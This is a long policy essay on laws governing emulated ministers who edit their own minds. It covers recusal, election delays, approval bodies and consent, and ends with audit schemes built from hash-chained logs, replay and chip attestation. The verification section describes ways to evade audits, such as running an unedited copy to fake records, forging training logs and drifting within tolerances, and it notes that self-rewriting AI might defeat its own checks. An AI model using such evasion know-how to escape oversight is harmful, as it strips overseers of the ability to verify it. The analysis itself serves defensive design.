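Roberts's worry about line-drawing is a reason to prefer a broad ban to a flexible standard. If the law forbade only edits that would make a reasonable person doubt an officeholder's judgement, courts would soon face many questions about which edits those were. Under a broad ban, they would mostly need to establish whether someone had written to the officeholder's stored state.

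Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should judge her own cause a "half-truth", because governments break it constantly. Many legislatures set their members' salaries and draw the districts that elect them. Sometimes no impartial person is available, and sometimes impartiality sacrifices too much expertise, independence or energy. He thinks it is never enough to object that someone is judging her own cause without also asking whether anyone else could do it better. For a minister's edit, the people who appointed her are obvious candidates to judge. They know less than she does about living with the fear, but they can judge whether they still want her in office.

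The analogy with judges fails at the remedy, because recusal removes a judge from only one case, which a colleague can hear. An edit to the minister's fear of conflict would affect her negotiations, her handling of officials, her arguments in cabinet and possibly her willingness to use force. If she withdrew from all of those, she would effectively have left office.

If a faulty software update changed how every emulated judge in a country learns, none could claim to be impartial about whether the change was lawful. American courts face this problem in cases about judicial pay, and *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) gives the usual solution: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." Under that rule, the edited judges would decide cases about their own edits, which is a good reason to keep some biological judges.

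Recusal law also requires a stake or a prejudice, and an edited officeholder may have neither. A minister who edits out fear doesn't become biased towards anybody. The public's complaint is that it no longer has the person it chose. An eligibility rule, as Vermeule (2001) calls it in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, is a better model for that complaint, because it restricts who may hold a post instead of who may decide a case. The American constitution, for example, bars sitting members of Congress from executive and judicial posts, so they can't vote themselves a better job and take it while keeping their seats. In 1791 the assembly writing a French constitution made its own members ineligible for the first legislature under it.

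Recusal is more useful as a substitute for an edit. The emulated judge who discovers that she sentences one ethnic group too harshly can pass those cases to colleagues until her term ends. This would protect those defendants from her bias at once. The minister could likewise send a deputy to the negotiations she handles worst. Recusal won't work when a fault affects everything an officeholder does or when nobody can take over, but it removes much of the hardship the ban would cause.

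### Delaying an edit until after an election

Members of Congress set their own pay, which is another way of judging one's own cause. The Twenty-seventh Amendment leaves that decision with them but delays any change in pay until after an election to the House of Representatives, as the Constitution Annotated's *Congressional Pay Limitation* (2017) explains.

The Twenty-Seventh Amendment answered state conventions that feared Congress would abuse its power over pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 1* (2023), Congress proposed it in 1789, but only six states had ratified it by the end of 1791. Nearly two centuries later Gregory Watson, an undergraduate in Texas, argued in a class paper that states could still ratify it. He lobbied their legislatures, and it became law in 1992. The Constitution is stricter with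 the president, whose pay can't change at all during his term, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 216*. The ban on self-editing resembles the president's rule, while delaying edits until the next term would resemble the rule for Congress.

Delay discourages self-dealing partly through uncertainty. A legislator who votes for a delayed pay rise may lose her seat before it takes effect, and then her successor gets the money. Vermeule uses the term "veil rule" for a rule that leaves decision-makers unsure who will benefit from what they decide. Delay would create little of this uncertainty for the minister, because nobody else can receive her edit and she could still have it as a private citizen if she lost office.

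Suppose the officeholder announces in her first year that she wants to lose her fear, and the engineer waits to make the edit until voters or the committee have given her a second term. She would have time to reconsider, and the public would get a vote, knowing what she planned. But they would be choosing a mind that didn't exist yet and relying on her account of it.

Lawsuits over the amendment also suggest how people might get around a delay. In 1989 Congress passed a law that adjusts its members' pay automatically each year. Representative John Boehner argued that many of these adjustments took effect without an election in between. *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment and Congressional Compensation Part 5* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes how an appeals court rejected his claim in *Boehner v. Anderson* (1994). The judges treated the 1989 act as the only relevant law, and it had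 changed no one's pay until after the 1990 election. A minister could try something similar by announcing one programme of small yearly edits. Only the first edit would have to wait for an election. To prevent this, the law would have to treat each edit separately.

Members have since sued for the opposite reason, that Congress has repeatedly blocked the automatic rises and frozen their pay since 2009. Roll Call's *Judge weighs in on lawmaker cost-of-living case* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Judge Eric Bruggink found that a law blocking a scheduled rise also changes pay and so has to wait for an election. A rule on self-editing should instead let a minister cancel a scheduled edit at any time. If cancelling counted as a change, she might have to undergo an edit she no longer wanted.

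Bruggink did not settle when an election "intervenes". The same question would arise for an emulated minister whose own party reappoints her without a contest. If that formality were enough to end the delay, the delay would protect very little.

### Five forms of the rule

The minister's request would be handled differently under each of five possible rules. No country has had to choose among these rules, so the comparison below is an inference from the legal models.

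| Form | What the minister may do | What it protects | What it costs | Abuse it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Have no edit until her full term has run, even if she resigns | The mind that the committee approved, with no exceptions to argue over | She keeps the fear for years, and the law controls her mind even after she has left office | Editing herself just before she is considered for the post |
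| Resignation first | Leave office, have the edit and stand again later | The public's choice, and her freedom to edit herself | The country loses a minister, perhaps at a bad moment | Resigning on Friday and returning on Monday |
| Delay until the next term | Announce the edit now and have it if she wins another term | The public's chance to object beforehand | Voters must judge a mind they can't yet observe | A formal reappointment, or one announcement that covers many edits |
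| Disclosure and recusal | Have the edit tonight, publish it and withdraw from affected matters | Her freedom, and some public knowledge | Colleagues take over much of her work | Drawing the list of affected matters too narrowly, or using an edit to escape a hard decision |
| Prior approval | Apply, and have the edit if an outside body agrees | The chance to treat illness and correct serious faults | Delay, intrusion and guesswork about the effects | Control of the approving body by her allies or enemies |

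Disclosure with recusal looks like the weakest option for this edit. A judge can usually explain why people might doubt her impartiality, but nobody could yet say what else the minister's edit had changed. The minister would probably have to list the affected matters herself, which brings back the conflict of interest.

A minister might also use recusal to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision, such as signing a treaty. She could request an edit that plausibly affects her view of the treaty, then withdraw and let a colleague sign. The Federal Judicial Center's guide to disqualification covers a judge's duty to decide as well as the duty to withdraw, and ministers would need a similar duty to decide.

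An absolute ban protects the public a little better than a resignation rule, because it stops an officeholder from resigning, editing her mind and quickly returning to power. But it does so by forbidding her to edit her own mind even as a private citizen, which is hard to justify once she has no power to misuse. A resignation rule could deal with quick returns by requiring a minimum gap, perhaps a year, and a new round of questioning. The gap should be measured in calendar time, because at five times human speed she could live through a year in about ten weeks, which would give the people who have to judge her too little time to observe her.

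Resignation is also better than delay, because the public would be choosing someone who had already had the edit. Delay is easier on the government, since nobody leaves mid-term, and it may be good enough for minor posts.

For the minister, the best of the five is probably resignation followed by a gap, with recusal available while she stays unedited. Prior approval would be a useful addition for an officeholder who is ill or whose memory a hardware fault has damaged, because leaving such a person untreated until she resigns seems cruel. It is much riskier as the general rule, because its safety would depend on who gave the approval and whether they could predict an edit's effects.

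### After a breach

Suppose the minister has her mind edited in secret, and investigators find out eight months later. By then she has signed a treaty, dismissed two senior officials and approved hundreds of regulations. The law could remove her, reopen her decisions or restore her earlier mind.

Removal is the natural response, because the committee never approved the person now in office. But if removal were automatic, a government's enemies could bring it down by secretly editing its ministers. Automatic removal would also be harsh on an officeholder whose edit was minor and whom the public still wanted.

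The rule could usefully separate protecting the public from punishing the minister. Any non-trivial unauthorised edit, whoever made it, would suspend her powers while the committee questioned her again. If an enemy had edited her, the committee could confirm her in office as she now was. If she had knowingly edited herself, she would lose the post. She would also have to wait at least as long to return as someone who had resigned honestly, because otherwise editing herself secretly and then apologising would be quicker than obeying the law.

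Her decisions are a harder problem. In *Caperton* the Supreme Court could reverse one judgment and send the case back, but the minister's edit may have influenced everything she did for eight months. Cancelling all her decisions from that period would hurt people who had relied on them in good faith. A recent American ruling gives some idea of the scale. According to Political Wire's *Biden-Era Spending Law Found Unconstitutional* (2026), a federal appeals court held in November 2026 that a huge spending law passed four years earlier was unconstitutional because many members of Congress had let colleagues vote on their behalf.

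A more moderate rule would let her decisions stand unless someone they harmed challenged them within a fixed period. The challenger would have to show that the decision depended on her personal judgement, which is probably true of the dismissals but not of routine regulations. If the challenge succeeded, a new minister could make the decision again.

Roberts asked whether a judge's failure to withdraw should count if it made no difference to the result. Reviewers could try to test this for an emulated minister by starting the snapshot from her first day in office, giving that copy the same papers and seeing whether she decided the same way. A single run would prove little, because the copy would lack whatever the minister had learned before the edit, and small random differences could change a close decision. The reviewers would also have created a person for a legal test and would have to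 decide what to do with her. Giving the papers to a new minister would usually be better.

Restoring the minister's earlier mind is the worst of the three remedies, though it looks the neatest. The U.S. Code's section on recusal allows something similar for financial interests. A judge who discovers well into a case that she owns shares in one of the parties may sell them and carry on, so long as the outcome couldn't substantially affect them. A minister can't undo an edit as cleanly, since a restoration would either erase eight months of her memories or leave her fearless habits in place.

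Restoration would also be a direct edit, and the state might impose it on someone who objected. The edited minister may be glad to have lost her fear, and a forced return could seem to her like the destruction of the person she has become, which is a far heavier penalty than losing a job. A government with that power would also have a reason to accuse troublesome ministers of editing themselves, because a conviction would let it rewrite their minds. If she wants her old fear back after leaving office, an engineer can restore it. The law should not make restoration a punishment or a condition of keeping her post.

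## Who may authorize exceptions

If a minister loses her post for secretly editing her mind, she needs someone who can approve an edit when she has a good reason for one. A hardware fault might corrupt her memory of the last budget, or she might fall into a depression that therapy doesn't lift, and it would be cruel to make her resign before anyone could help. But whoever can approve edits could also approve a bad one, or press her to accept one.

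### Repair, treatment, security and emergencies

Four kinds of request seem likely. No law sorts edits to a mind this way, so the classification is inferred from how emulations would work.

Repairing damage is the easiest case. Suppose a failing chip scrambles part of the minister's stored state on Tuesday night. Engineers can use Monday's snapshot to find the values the fault changed and restore them. Repair is harder if nobody notices the fault until the autumn, because by then she will have formed new memories around the gap. A software fault that predates her appointment raises another problem. If her learning rule has been slightly wrong since engineers first started her, correcting it gives her a mind that she has never had and that the committee never questioned.

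Treatment of mental illness aims to restore an earlier mood. Early engineers couldn't copy the old mood from a snapshot, because the file doesn't store mood separately. They would more likely imitate an antidepressant, and a person on an antidepressant may be well without being quite as she was before.

Many security fixes would need no exception because they would change only the host computer. Fixes for weaknesses in the person's own mind are harder to handle. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find psychological vulnerabilities, then use the perfected attack on every copy. If an enemy found a sequence of images that made the minister trust whoever showed it to her, engineers might be able to protect her only by changing how she responds to images, which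 would make her slightly different from the person the committee approved.

Enhancement in an emergency deliberately puts an officeholder's mind into a new state. A commander under attack might ask to do without sleep, or to keep more of the battle in mind at once. This is the weakest case for an exception, because an emergency leaves little time to check what else the edit does, and a mistake could be disastrous. The commander could instead add staff, use simulated caffeine or run faster within whatever limit the law sets. Emergency exceptions also tend to outlast the emergency. A first version of the law should probably make no exception for enhancement.

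Lawyers will argue over the word "restoration", because nearly any edit restores something. The minister with the fear of conflict could say that she was fearless at nineteen and only wants her old self back. A widowed minister could ask for her mood from the week before her husband died, although grief is a normal response. A snapshot records what state a minister was in on a given day, but not whether that state was healthy or which day to choose.

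The best legal baseline is probably the officeholder as she was when the committee approved her. An edit would count as restoration if it reversed the effects of later damage or illness and changed no more than necessary. Treating a depression that began in office would qualify, but removing a fear of conflict that the minister already had when she was appointed would not. This test is hard on someone whose depression began before her appointment, because doctors have just as much reason to help her. She should be able to have treatment too, but the committee would not have assessed the person she became, so it should treat her return as a new appointment.

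### Who should decide

The table compares seven possible authorizing bodies. Nobody has run such a system, so the entries are judgements about how each would probably behave.

| Body | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Incentive to abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officeholder | None | Knows how the problem feels, but not what the edit will do | Immediate | Strong: she may want to keep power or escape guilt |
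| Medical board | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Good on illness, weak on what the public would accept | Days | Moderate: it may please the government by calling awkward traits illnesses |
| Court | Usually good | Relies on expert witnesses | Weeks, or hours for an urgent order | Low, unless the government controls the judges |
| Legislature | Poor, because parties take sides | Weak on medicine, better on public opinion | Weeks | Strong: a majority can protect an ally or weaken an opponent |
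| Voters | Good | Weak on medicine, but they know whether they still want her | Months | Low |
| An earlier snapshot of her | Free of recent pressure, but shares her ambitions | Knows her earlier values and nothing since | Hours or days | Moderate: she wants her own values to stay in power |
| Panel of several bodies | Good if rivals choose the members | Broad | Slow, unless it is a standing body | Low, because several bodies would have to collude |

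Americans have had a similar argument about sick presidents. Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1967, lets the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet declare a president unable to do his job. According to the Congressional Research Service, the amendment's supporters chose these people because they work close to the president and are likely to know his condition. The obvious worry was that a vice president would seize power, but later commentators thought officials were more likely to be too timid to act. In 1988 the Miller Center Commission expected Cabinet members to be "overly reluctant" to admit publicly that a president had any deficiencies. When Ronald Reagan was shot in March 1981 and had surgery under anaesthetic, officials discussed the amendment, but nobody invoked it.

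Congress may substitute another body for the Cabinet. People have suggested doctors, Supreme Court justices and the Surgeon General as members. But Congress has to create the body by law, so a president can veto the bill that would set up a panel that might examine him.

In April 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin proposed a 17-member panel. The four party leaders in Congress would each choose two members, each party would add four former senior officials, and those sixteen would elect a chair (Cervantes, *Democrats float 25th Amendment commission for Trump*). The members would include physicians and psychiatrists, and after a medical examination a majority could vote to suspend the president if the vice president agreed (Schwartz, *Dems file 25th Amendment bill amid Trump outbursts*). Fifty Democrats sponsored the bill in response to Donald Trump's conduct, and a White House spokesperson called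 Raskin a "lightweight". Even a good panel will look like a partisan attack to a leader's supporters if it is proposed during a fight over that leader. A country would do better to set up its panel before it appoints any emulated ministers, while nobody knows whose allies the panel will have to judge.

Courts are more independent than a Cabinet, but they have little experience judging leaders' minds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 1* notes that the Supreme Court has never definitively interpreted the amendment. Judges are better placed to decide whether a minister asked freely for an edit than to predict what it would do to her.

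Requiring two bodies to approve an exception makes harmful edits less likely to be allowed but helpful ones more likely to be refused. Suppose a medical board and a court would each approve one in ten harmful edits and refuse one in ten helpful ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve 1% of harmful edits (0.1 × 0.1), and at least one will refuse 19% of helpful edits (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

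These numbers are invented, and in practice the two bodies' mistakes would overlap if both relied on the same engineers' report. The trade still seems worth making for a powerful post, because a minister who is refused can resign and have the edit anyway. Giving the two bodies different questions would help. The board could decide whether she is ill and whether a milder edit would work, and the court could decide whether her consent is genuine.

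### Asking an earlier snapshot

The state holds a snapshot of the minister from the day she took office, so it could run that earlier version and ask what she thinks of the edit. One safeguard Bostrom and Shulman suggest is to have earlier saved states of a digital mind watch the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. An edited minister may see nothing to reverse, but the earlier minister doesn't have the motives the edit introduced. She is also the closest available version of the person the committee chose.

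But the minister's earlier self knows nothing of the years since the snapshot. If the minister handled a strike badly in her second year and learned from it to compromise with a union she used to despise, her earlier self may mistake that compromise for a symptom and blame the edit. Someone could brief her on what she missed, but whoever wrote the briefing could steer her verdict. If she spent months absorbing it, she would no longer be quite the same earlier self they had wanted to consult. A later snapshot would know more. If doctors first noticed the minister's depression in March, a snapshot from February might do, unless she was already ill by then.

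The earlier minister, run from a snapshot, isn't impartial either. If she also dislikes her fear of conflict, she may gladly approve its removal. A veto would let her overrule everything the minister has learned in office, which is a small version of lock-in. Running the snapshot also creates a person who expects to begin a new job, learns that someone else has been doing it for three years, and would need a life after giving her decision.

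A running snapshot of the minister would be more useful as a witness than as a judge. The medical board might want to know what she hoped doctors would leave alone if she ever fell ill. But the minister can answer most such questions in writing on her first day, so that no one has to be created to answer them. Starting the snapshot makes sense only if a great deal depends on an answer she didn't write down.

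### Consent and the power to reshape a ruler

A body that can authorize edits to a minister's mind may endanger her and, through her, everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman expect some governments to alter minds to make people loyal, and they expect employers, religious authorities and political movements to apply pressure too. A prime minister might have a defence minister who keeps objecting to a war. If he dismissed her, people would notice, and she could tell them why he did it. But if a friendly medical board called her doubts an anxiety disorder and doctors treated it, she would stay in her post, looking and sounding the same, and vote for the war.

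A body that can only approve a minister's requests to edit her mind still has leverage over her, because it can hint that it would allow the treatment she needs if the treatment went a little further. A power to order edits would be much worse, and the law shouldn't give it to anyone. Colleagues who think a minister is unfit should take away her powers rather than change her mind through edits.

In the 2015 story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, an emulated man called LoadBear sets out the legal terms on which strangers may run copies of him in 2040. Anyone who wants to edit a running copy needs either his permission or a recognised third party's confirmation that editing him without permission is the least bad option. A drunk copy can't waive the terms. LoadBear regards being edited without being asked as being deleted and replaced by a different program.

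The story's wording is useful, though it isn't evidence of how such a rule would work. LoadBear requires permission *or* outside confirmation, which may be reasonable for a private person. The law should require both while a minister holds power, because her consent protects her from her colleagues and outside approval protects the public from her.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, even those as capable as an adult human, particularly when someone has engineered the consent. A government could secretly make a minister more compliant and then ask her to agree to the edit it really wanted, and her consent might look genuine. The judge who checks her consent should therefore find out who first suggested the edit, and interview her where her colleagues can't listen or interfere. She should be free to withdraw her consent until the engineers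 begin the edit.

An officeholder may not be able to consent, either because a fault has left her unable to follow a conversation or because she is so ill that she agrees to anything. Doctors may have to treat a biological patient at once, but operators can pause an emulated patient, who will experience nothing while others decide. Her powers would pass to a deputy. Doctors would then decide on her treatment under the same law as for any other patient, guided by any instructions she had written in advance, like those some psychiatric patients write. She would get her powers back only after the committee had questioned her again.

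An emulated officeholder's rivals could use a pause as a quiet coup. To prevent that, operators should have to restart her after a few days unless a court renews the pause.

### Handing over power during treatment

The public risks much less if a minister isn't governing while engineers alter her mind. She could step aside without resigning, as a US president can under Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The president sends the leaders of both houses of Congress a written declaration that he is unable to do his job, and the vice president acts in his place until he sends a second declaration that he is able to resume.

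Presidents have used section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment four times, each time because they were going under anaesthesia. Reagan handed over his powers for just under eight hours in July 1985 so that surgeons could remove a polyp from his intestine. His letter denied that the amendment's drafters had meant it for such short absences, but the Congressional Research Service reports that most opinion counts the episode as a use of section 3. George W. Bush used the section explicitly for colonoscopies in June 2002 and July 2007, for a little over two hours each time. Joseph Biden used it for a routine procedure in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2024).

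In 2002 Bush woke at 7:31 but didn't resume his powers until 9:24, after his doctor examined him. The doctor reportedly recommended the extra time to make sure the sedative had no aftereffects. No law required him to wait. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 213* traces section 3 partly to a 1958 letter agreement between President Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon, under which the president alone decided when he had recovered. Congress kept that feature so presidents wouldn't be afraid to step aside. Biden took his powers back with a single sentence in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* declaring himself able, and offered no medical evidence.

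Letting a president certify their own recovery is good enough after a sedative, which wears off and leaves the same person. But an edit is supposed to last, so someone else should decide whether an edited minister returns to office, because she would judge her own recovery by her new standards.

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets other people suspend a president's powers, but it favours the president. If the vice president and Cabinet declare him unable to serve, he can reply that he is fit. They then have four days to object, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 6* (2024) explains. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, plus up to 48 hours to assemble. He gets his powers back unless two-thirds of both houses vote that he is unable to serve. Nobody had used section 4 by the November 2026 elections, according to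 IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment*.

Favouring the president, as the Twenty-fifth Amendment does, is sensible when his mind is still the one people elected. After an edit nobody can be sure of that, so the emulated minister should stay out of power until someone confirms her. The amendment also lets others suspend a president's powers without giving them authority to alter his mind, and that feature is worth copying exactly.

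### A minister with severe depression

Suppose the minister becomes severely depressed in her third year. She wakes at four every morning, can't choose between two drafts of a letter and believes that a failed negotiation was entirely her fault. Therapy needs no permission, but two months of it make little difference. Her doctors propose adjusting receptors in her simulated brain to mimic an antidepressant, and she needs an exception for that. No government has handled such a request, so the procedure described here is a proposal.

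She begins by signing a declaration that hands her powers to her deputy, and the government announces it the same day. Section 3 might already allow something like this, since the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could cover a president's intense grief, but no president has used it for months at a time. If she refused to step aside, the other ministers and the medical board could jointly suspend her, and she could appeal to a court.

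The board examines the officeholder and finds that her depression began in office and that the proposed edit is the mildest one likely to work. A judge then interviews her alone. Depression makes her capacity to consent hard to judge, because she may understand every risk and not care what happens to her. If the judge doubts that she can consent, doctors should treat her under the rules for patients who can't consent.

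The engineers want to test the edit on a copy first. They would copy her as she is now, adjust the copy's receptors, and watch for ten weeks of the copy's life to see whether her mood lifts and whether she is still slow to escalate. At five times human speed, this would take two weeks. A second, untreated copy would show how much she might have improved without the edit.

The ethical objection is that each copy would be a severely depressed woman who learns that she is the subject of the experiment. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an accurate emulation would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. They also advise against creating a mind that will probably be unhappy, whether or not it would be glad to exist. On their account, running the copy faster wouldn't reduce her suffering, because she would still experience all ten weeks.

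These claims are tentative, and someone who doubts that emulations are conscious will worry less about the copy. But a state that trusts an emulated person to run a ministry is poorly placed to argue that a copy of her doesn't matter. The minister's permission doesn't settle the question either, because although the copy would remember giving it, the copy is the one who would go through the trial and might be deleted at the end.

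The untreated copy looks impossible to justify, since she would have to stay ill for the trial. A treated copy might be acceptable if the edit could do permanent harm, provided she was treated at once, could stop the trial and kept running afterwards. For a simulated antidepressant, the suspension makes a copy largely unnecessary. While suspended, the minister holds no power, so engineers can treat her directly and watch the results without putting the public at risk. They would save a snapshot beforehand and leave it switched off. She could agree in advance that they should restore it if the treatment made her much worse, though she would lose the weeks since it was saved.

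The board and the judge both approve the edit in writing. They name the receptors and the largest permitted adjustment, and anything beyond that needs a new application.

Before the minister returns to office, the government publishes her diagnosis, a plain description of the edit and the names of those who approved it. Her therapy notes stay private, and the technical records go to whoever checks compliance. However, a minister who expects headlines about her depression may hide it, and voters would then know as little as they did about Eden's drugs. Announcing only that she had been ill would protect her better, but it would conceal that engineers had altered her mind, which voters need to know to judge whether she is still the person they trusted.

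After three months she feels well. The committee that appointed her questions her again about conflict and escalation, with her clock at ordinary speed. If it doesn't decide within thirty days, a court decides instead, so her opponents can't keep her out by stalling.

Suppose the treatment does more than restore her, and she turns out to be cheerful, quick and unafraid of conflict. The committee may decide that it likes her this way, or it may miss the caution it chose her for and appoint someone else. If she is replaced, she keeps her mind as it now is and can apply for office again like anybody else.

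## How compliance could be verified

Once the treated minister is back at work, people may want to know whether anyone has edited her mind without authorisation, and whether her values have changed. Either can happen without the other. An engineer might secretly adjust her receptors to help her sleep without changing her values, while two hard years in office might make her callous without any edit. The ban forbids only the unauthorised edit. Computer scientists know a good deal about detecting secret changes to ordinary software, but nobody has a reliable way to measure a person's values.

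No one has built a system for checking emulated officeholders. The scheme described here is inferred from existing and proposed tools for checking software, AI agents and AI model training.

### Why one fingerprint is not enough

Engineers often check that a file is unaltered by computing its *hash*, a short number that depends on everything in the file. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If the committee published the hash of the minister's snapshot on her first day, anyone with access to the stored snapshot could later confirm that it hadn't changed.

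The running minister would stop matching that hash almost at once. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that a brain depends on constant change. Activity switches genes on and off, and nerve cells form new synapses and lose unused ones. An emulation that can learn has to reproduce at least some of this, so her hash would change whether an engineer had removed her fear or she had only read a sentence. Comparing her first snapshot with one from her third year wouldn't help much either, because the two files would differ in a vast number of places and auditors couldn't tell which differences came from experience.

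A fixed hash works for things that should never change, such as the program that applies the update rule f. For everything else, auditors have to check that her state at the end of each interval is the one f produces from her state at the beginning, given what she saw and heard in between. If that holds for every interval since her first day, apart from approved edits, nobody has secretly written to her mind.

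### A chain of records

Simulations of this kind advance in discrete steps, and Linssen and Koene note that the state is typically well defined only before and after each one. Operators could therefore pause the minister between two steps at the end of every hour and record exactly what state she was in. She wouldn't notice. A full scheme might work like this:

1. On her first day, the committee saves a snapshot, x(0), and publishes its hash, c(0) = H(x(0)). The snapshot itself stays secret.
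2. A recorder, running outside her mind, logs everything that reaches her and everything she says and does. It also logs any approved edit, with the signatures of the people who approved it. R(n) is the log for hour n.
3. At the end of each hour, the recorder computes c(n) = H(c(n−1), x(n), R(n)) and publishes it. Because each hash depends on the previous one, anyone who altered an old entry would have to replace every later hash too, and other people would already have copies.
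4. The chips that run her regularly sign a statement of which program they are running.
5. An independent party chooses some of the hours, loads her state from the start of each and runs it again with the logged inputs and edits. If she ends up in a different state, or says something different, the log is missing something that affected her.

The linked hashes are old technology. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, applies a related design across the internet. *NovaFabric* is a system for recording what AI agents do. In the paper's tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering tried on its sealed records.

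*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes a similar signed log for AI systems that improve themselves, covering every change a system makes to its own training code and every intermediate version. But a system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite whatever makes it checkable, and according to the paper, no AI design proposed so far clearly avoids this. An emulated minister is an easier case, because the recorder can be a separate program that neither she nor her engineers control.

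A log of approved edits needs to be paired with a gate that blocks unapproved ones. McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, built such a gate into a small programming language. A program in this language can obtain a description of itself and draft a new version, but it can't run the new version until an inspector approves it. In McCann's example, a text classifier proposes switching to a stronger language model because its confidence has fallen below 0.7. If the inspector approves, a ledger records the hashes of the old and new versions, the differences between them and the evidence for the change. McCann also gives computer-checked proofs that no sequence of operations available to a program bypasses the gate.

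Those proofs assume that the underlying system enforces its own rules, so they offer no protection against someone who can open the machine. McCann's inspector also checks only a program's structure, such as which tools it would use and what it might cost to run. Rice's theorem, a result in logic, rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs will behave. A gate around the minister's mind could confirm that an engineer had altered only the approved receptors, and by no more than the permitted amount, but it couldn't predict how the change would affect her caution.

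The signed statements in step 4 are called *attestation*. A chip uses a secret key to sign a hash of the program it has loaded, and outsiders compare that hash with the hash of the approved program. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat attestation, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on the training of large AI models, also calls for inspectors to examine a random sample of chips for damage. The minister's government would probably own the building that houses her, so her chips would need inspections too, and the inspectors should not answer to that government.

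Under the same proposal, chips save copies of their memory at random times, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent data just beforehand. Dishonest operators might similarly run two versions of the minister, an edited one that governs and an unedited one that produces flawless records. Logging the minister's decisions makes this harder, because the unedited version would have to reach the same decisions when replayed. The operators might then invent inputs that lead it to those decisions. Outsiders could catch some of the invented inputs if everyone who met the minister kept a signed copy of the conversation and auditors compared a few of these copies with the log.

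Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that a corrupt person who controlled the recorder's signing key could sign a false record, and that no later check would detect it. A country could reduce this danger by splitting the key between, say, a court and the opposition, so that neither could sign alone.

### What replay needs

Replay works only if the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same result. Ordinary computers don't guarantee this when many processors share a calculation. A typical machine that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001 if it starts with the first two numbers, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. Thousands of processors may finish in a different order on each run, which changes the order in which they add their results. If brains are as chaotic as Sandberg and Bostrom suspect, the tiny difference would grow until the replayed minister chose different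 words.

Engineers could prevent this by fixing the order of every calculation, though that would probably slow the officeholder down. Any noise in the model would have to come from a random number generator whose starting value the recorder had logged. Analogue chips would be unsuitable, since Linssen and Koene list electrical noise and differences between components among the basic limits of such chips.

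Another approach is to accept small mismatches. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) does this, and may be the working system most similar to the minister's audit. It is meant to check that a scientist trained a neural network the way she claims. During training, she regularly commits to hashes of her intermediate results. Afterwards, a second scientist reruns short, randomly chosen stretches of the training. His results need only match hers within a tolerance, which he sets by rerunning parts of a training run of his own.

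A tolerance is riskier for a minister. Operators could alter her slightly every hour, always in the same direction and within the tolerance, and the changes might add up to a different person. Nguyen and colleagues report that other researchers have already forged training logs that pass an earlier, similar check, with less work than honest training takes. Exact reproducibility would justify a large loss of speed.

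The log also has to be complete. In tests, *NovaFabric* recorded every expected call to a language model and every call to one standard type of tool. But it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios should have produced, because it did not yet cover some types of event. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten tasks in which agents used tools, only two ran to the end, because the system could not feed the tools' original responses back in. An incomplete log of an AI agent can still be useful, but if the minister's log missed a single sound, the replay could diverge from the original run and the difference could look like an edit.

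A mismatch would therefore be a reason to investigate, and perhaps to suspend her powers meanwhile, but it wouldn't prove her guilt, since a faulty chip or a microphone that failed to log a cough could also cause one.

### How much to replay

An edit causes a mismatch only in the hour when someone makes it, because every later hour starts from the edited state and follows from it correctly. If auditors replay each hour with probability q, and m edits occur in separate hours, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^m.

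If auditors replay 1% of hours, they have a 1% chance of catching a single edit. If there are 100 edits, they have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of catching at least one. The costs in the table use the rough estimate of $40,000 an hour for the first emulations.

| Share of hours replayed | Chance of catching a single edit | At least one of 5 edits | At least one of 100 edits | Computing cost over four years |
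|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 63% | $14 million |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | Over 99.9% | $140 million |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Nearly 100% | $700 million |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $1.4 billion |

Sampling works much better against cheats who have to break the rules for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues use almost the same formula for a scientist who fabricates a share s of her training run. Checking k random stretches of the run catches her with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. If she fabricates a tenth of it, 22 checks give at least a 90% chance of catching her.

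*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* shows the same pattern for chip inspections. Suppose a company owns 1,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run within a month of its end. They need 243 inspections a year to catch a run the size of the one behind GPT-3, an early large language model, but only seven for a run about thirty times bigger. An engineer may need only one evening to remove the minister's fear, which is close to the worst case for random sampling.

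Auditors can improve the odds of catching a forbidden edit by choosing some of the hours they replay. They could replay every hour when engineers had access to the officeholder's hardware or operators had paused her, and the hours around any decision that surprised her colleagues. They should still check some hours at random, because otherwise her engineers would know which hours would not be checked.

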